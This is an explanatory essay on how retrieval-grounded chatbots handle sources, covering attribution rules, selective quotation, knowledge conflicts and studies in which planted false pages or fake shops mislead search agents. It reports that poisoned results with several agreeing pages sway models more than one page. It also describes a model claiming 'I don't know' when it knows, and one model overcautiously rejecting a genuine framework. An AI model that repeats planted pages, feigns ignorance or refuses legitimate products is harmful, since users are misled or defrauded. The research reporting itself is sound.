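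### Bad sources, selective quotation and "I don't know"

Under this standard, repeating a false statement from a source is negligent unless there was good reason to trust the source, even if the chatbot cites it. When it is negligent, the fault lies with the developer or whoever instructed the system. Evans and colleagues also hold these people responsible for misleading information they supply themselves. By this reasoning, the shop would be responsible for its chatbot's outdated closing time, much as Air Canada was for its chatbot's mistake about fares. A chatbot that picks its own pages from the web needs some way of judging their reliability, which FaithDial's rules don't provide.

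A chatbot can avoid some falsehoods by naming its source. If a shop's page says it closes at 5 pm but it actually closes at 4 pm, "According to its page, the shop closes at 5 pm" is still true, because it is a claim about the page. But chatbots often leave out words like "according to its page". A rater applying Rashkin and colleagues' test mentally adds them, and so approves a weaker claim than the one the user reads.

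Attributing a claim to a page helps only if users realise that the page could be wrong. Evans and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "I think the sun is bright today", which users may take as a statement about the weather while evaluators judge it as a statement about the system. They suggest that if users do misunderstand such sentences, evaluators could treat the sentences as direct claims about the world unless the system has clearly ruled out that reading.

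Selective quotation is a bigger gap in the rules. FaithDial's definition of faithfulness requires only that some part of K supports the reply, whatever the rest of K contains. Suppose K states that the Alder Bridge passed its inspection in 2019 and that engineers found serious cracks in it in 2023. If a user asks whether the bridge is safe, the reply "It passed its inspection in 2019" is true and attributable, but badly misleading. The reply would fail Evans and colleagues' test of broad truthfulness but pass their narrow standard, which almost never requires a system to disclose any particular fact.

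Their remedy is for users to ask follow-up questions, such as "Would a day of independent research change my mind?" A system that avoids negligent falsehoods would then have to say yes or refuse to answer, and a refusal would look suspicious. A chatbot confined to K could at least say whether anything in K counts against its claim, which is a simpler question. But the remedy depends on the user already suspecting that something is missing.

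Saying "I don't know" can be dishonest. If a model learned the shop's Saturday hours in training but the source K lacks them, FaithDial's rule still requires it to say it doesn't know. Evans and colleagues class "I don't know" as a statement about the system itself, which outsiders can check only indirectly, and they doubt that anyone can yet say what a language model believes. One such check is to ask the model the same question without K. If it reliably gives the right hours, "I don't know" is hard to defend as honest. "The page doesn't give Saturday hours" avoids the problem because it is true whatever the model has learned.

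### Sources that contradict what the model learned

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between the supplied text and what the model learned in training, between supplied texts, and within what the model learned. A model has the third kind if it gives different answers when someone rephrases a question.

FaithDial's rules require models to follow K, the supplied text, over their memory, but models don't do this consistently. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reports that they followed memory in some experiments and coherent supplied text in others. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a tendency to follow text that is coherent and seems authoritative. This tendency is useful when a page is newer than the model's training, but it also makes the model easier to mislead. Stronger or more recent models may be harder to mislead because they check retrieved claims against what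 they have learned.

*Memory vs. Context?* discusses earlier research on attention heads, the components that control which parts of the text influence the next word. Some heads steer the model towards the supplied text and others towards its memory, but they can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. A developer therefore can't make a model reliably follow K by adjusting a single head.

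Facts that change over time, or that people dispute, are particularly difficult. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) points out that the training data may contain contradictory versions of such a fact. The model then has no single remembered answer to compare with the page, so its memory is a weak check on pages that may be out of date. These are also the facts for which people most need an up-to-date source.

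### Sources that contradict each other

Either answer can count as faithful to K when two retrieved pages disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which answer models choose. They created 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, person or social media user, so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about real ones. Thirteen models with downloadable weights chose between the two answers. Each model saw every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour answers in certain positions.

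The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of answer A:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 0.2.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse these preferences. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

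The ranking is a reasonable rule of thumb, although governments and newspapers can also be wrong. The models' tendency to pick an answer rather than leave a question open is harder to defend. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a probability below 50%, even though nothing in the tables showed which answer was right. With no sources named, the option's average probability was 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.2% for OLMo-2 32B. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could instead report both answers and say where each comes from. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle such conflicts better.

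Asking a model to consider how reliable its documents are may not make its answers much more truthful. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small experiment in which gpt-oss-20b first assessed how trustworthy its documents were. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### False pages in search results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested what happens when one search result is false. The researchers generated four imaginary versions of the web, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and wrote 587 questions that models couldn't answer from training. Each question required evidence from several articles, and models could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the researchers put a plausible false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search results.

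| Correct answers | Ordinary results | One false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The models hardly searched more when the false article was present, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5's average number of tool calls rose from 6.45 to 6.61 per question. An answer that repeated the false article would still have passed an attribution check, because the article was part of K.

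The comparison with people is not entirely fair. It used a small sample of questions from one of the four webs, and the researchers had told participants that the content was synthetic, which may have made them more suspicious. The models were all made by OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and their prompt included no advice about checking sources.

More recent models vary widely in how often they recommend what planted pages promote. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models by adding such pages to real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product or service, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The experiment guaranteed that the planted pages would appear in the results, so these rates aren't estimates of everyday risk.

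Agreement between pages was especially persuasive. A single page with false signs of authority succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average, compared with 24.8% for three agreeing pages that seemed independent. Adding more distinct sources raised the rate, but repeating the same source didn't. Checking a claim against other pages therefore offers little protection if the same person wrote them all.

Chen and colleagues found that a planted page's position in the results also made little difference. This counts against the explanation suggested by Shah and Ozgur, who tested only the top position, that models rely too heavily on the top result. However, the two studies used different models and tasks.

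A model can also avoid false recommendations by distrusting everything. In a separate test about software for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine open-source framework, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several pages agreed. This makes negligence harder to judge, because Evans and colleagues would base that judgement partly on what other AI systems can do. Sonnet's perfect score on the main test suggests that models could have recognised the false claims, but it is a poor benchmark if Sonnet achieved it by distrusting genuine products too.

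### Shopping answers that lead to risky sites

*SafeSearch* (2025) reports that unreliable pages also turn up fairly often in ordinary search results and can make a model's answers worse. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often answer from the short extracts in search results without opening the page.

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of how often chatbots direct shoppers to risky websites. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. Podqi counted a site as risky if the site impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or was an abandoned address that a fraudster could take over. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports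 that the questions included where to buy a brand and what its regional websites were.

Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. The problem was worse for questions about regional shops, at 16%, and risky links appeared about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

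Podqi sells protection against such sites, so it has an interest in finding them. It also wrote the questions, and the results don't show how many people followed a link or lost money. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of the test, both in September, so the overall figure may not hold for long. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a different kind of test, in which 1.7% of answers to questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers contained malicious links.

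The usual precaution of checking the citation also fails against fake shops. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that fraudsters built convincing copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a retailer that had stopped trading independently. If a chatbot says that one of these sites is the retailer's shop and links to it, a user who follows the link will find a page that supports the claim, and can lose money there. To discover the fraud, the user needs a source besides the one the chatbot cited.

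### Whether a model should correct its source

The main argument for strict reliance on K is that a rater or user can check a reply by comparing it with a page, without having to find out what is true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their own standard requires some body to decide what counts as false, and that political interests might capture that body. Strict reliance avoids this problem and also makes responsibility clearer. If the bicycle shop's chatbot gives the wrong closing time because the page is wrong, the shop can correct the page and every later answer will improve. An error that comes from a model's training is much harder to trace and fix.

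The argument for letting a model use its own knowledge is that a source can contain errors the model could recognise. A chatbot that must repeat whatever it retrieves will pass on false claims from a fake shop or a planted article. It also cannot give correct answers that are missing from K, even when the model could supply them.

Which approach produces fewer errors depends on how reliable K is compared with the model's memory. Suppose K is right on 95% of questions and the model's memory on 80%, and that their errors are independent. If the model replaced K's answer with its own whenever they differed, it would correct K on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of questions but introduce an error on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. If K came from a poor web search and was right on only 60% of questions, the model would correct K on 32% and introduce an error on 12%.

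A real model could do better than this by overriding K only when it was very confident. But it would need to judge its own reliability accurately, and the research on abstention suggests that many models don't. The figures still show why strict reliance suits a company's well-kept help pages better than the open web.

One compromise is to keep the attribution rule but choose sources more carefully. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises the usual design for treating all retrieved documents as equally valid, and proposes adding a score for each source's reliability to the search ranking. The paper tests this only where labels for the type of source identify the unreliable documents, and a convincing fake shop would carry no such label.

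Another compromise is to let the model use its own knowledge but label it. Asked about Saturday, the bicycle shop's chatbot could reply, "The shop's page doesn't give Saturday hours. I seem to recall that it opens at 10 am, but that isn't from the page, so please call 555 0142 to check." This reply breaks FaithDial's attribution rule, because K doesn't support the time. But it could satisfy Evans and colleagues, who would allow a doubtful claim if the system expresses suitable uncertainty. A judge could apply the "according to" test to the part about the page and check the recollection separately.

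The same approach works when what the model learned conflicts with its source. The chatbot could give the page's answer, point out the conflict, and suggest a way to settle it. The user then gets a possible correction and keeps the answer they can check.

Labels are useful only if they are accurate, and a model that can cite a page it didn't use could also label a remembered fact as coming from K. Developers could check labels the way researchers have checked citations, by changing a fact in the source.

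Users may also stop noticing labels if every sentence has one. Evans and colleagues worry that caveats could become like terms of service, which almost nobody reads, though they expect users' irritation to discourage developers from adding too many. A chatbot could label only claims from outside K and use ordinary citations for the rest. Even then, a bank might reasonably forbid its chatbot to quote a fee from memory, however clearly labelled, because a customer could act on the number and forget the warning.
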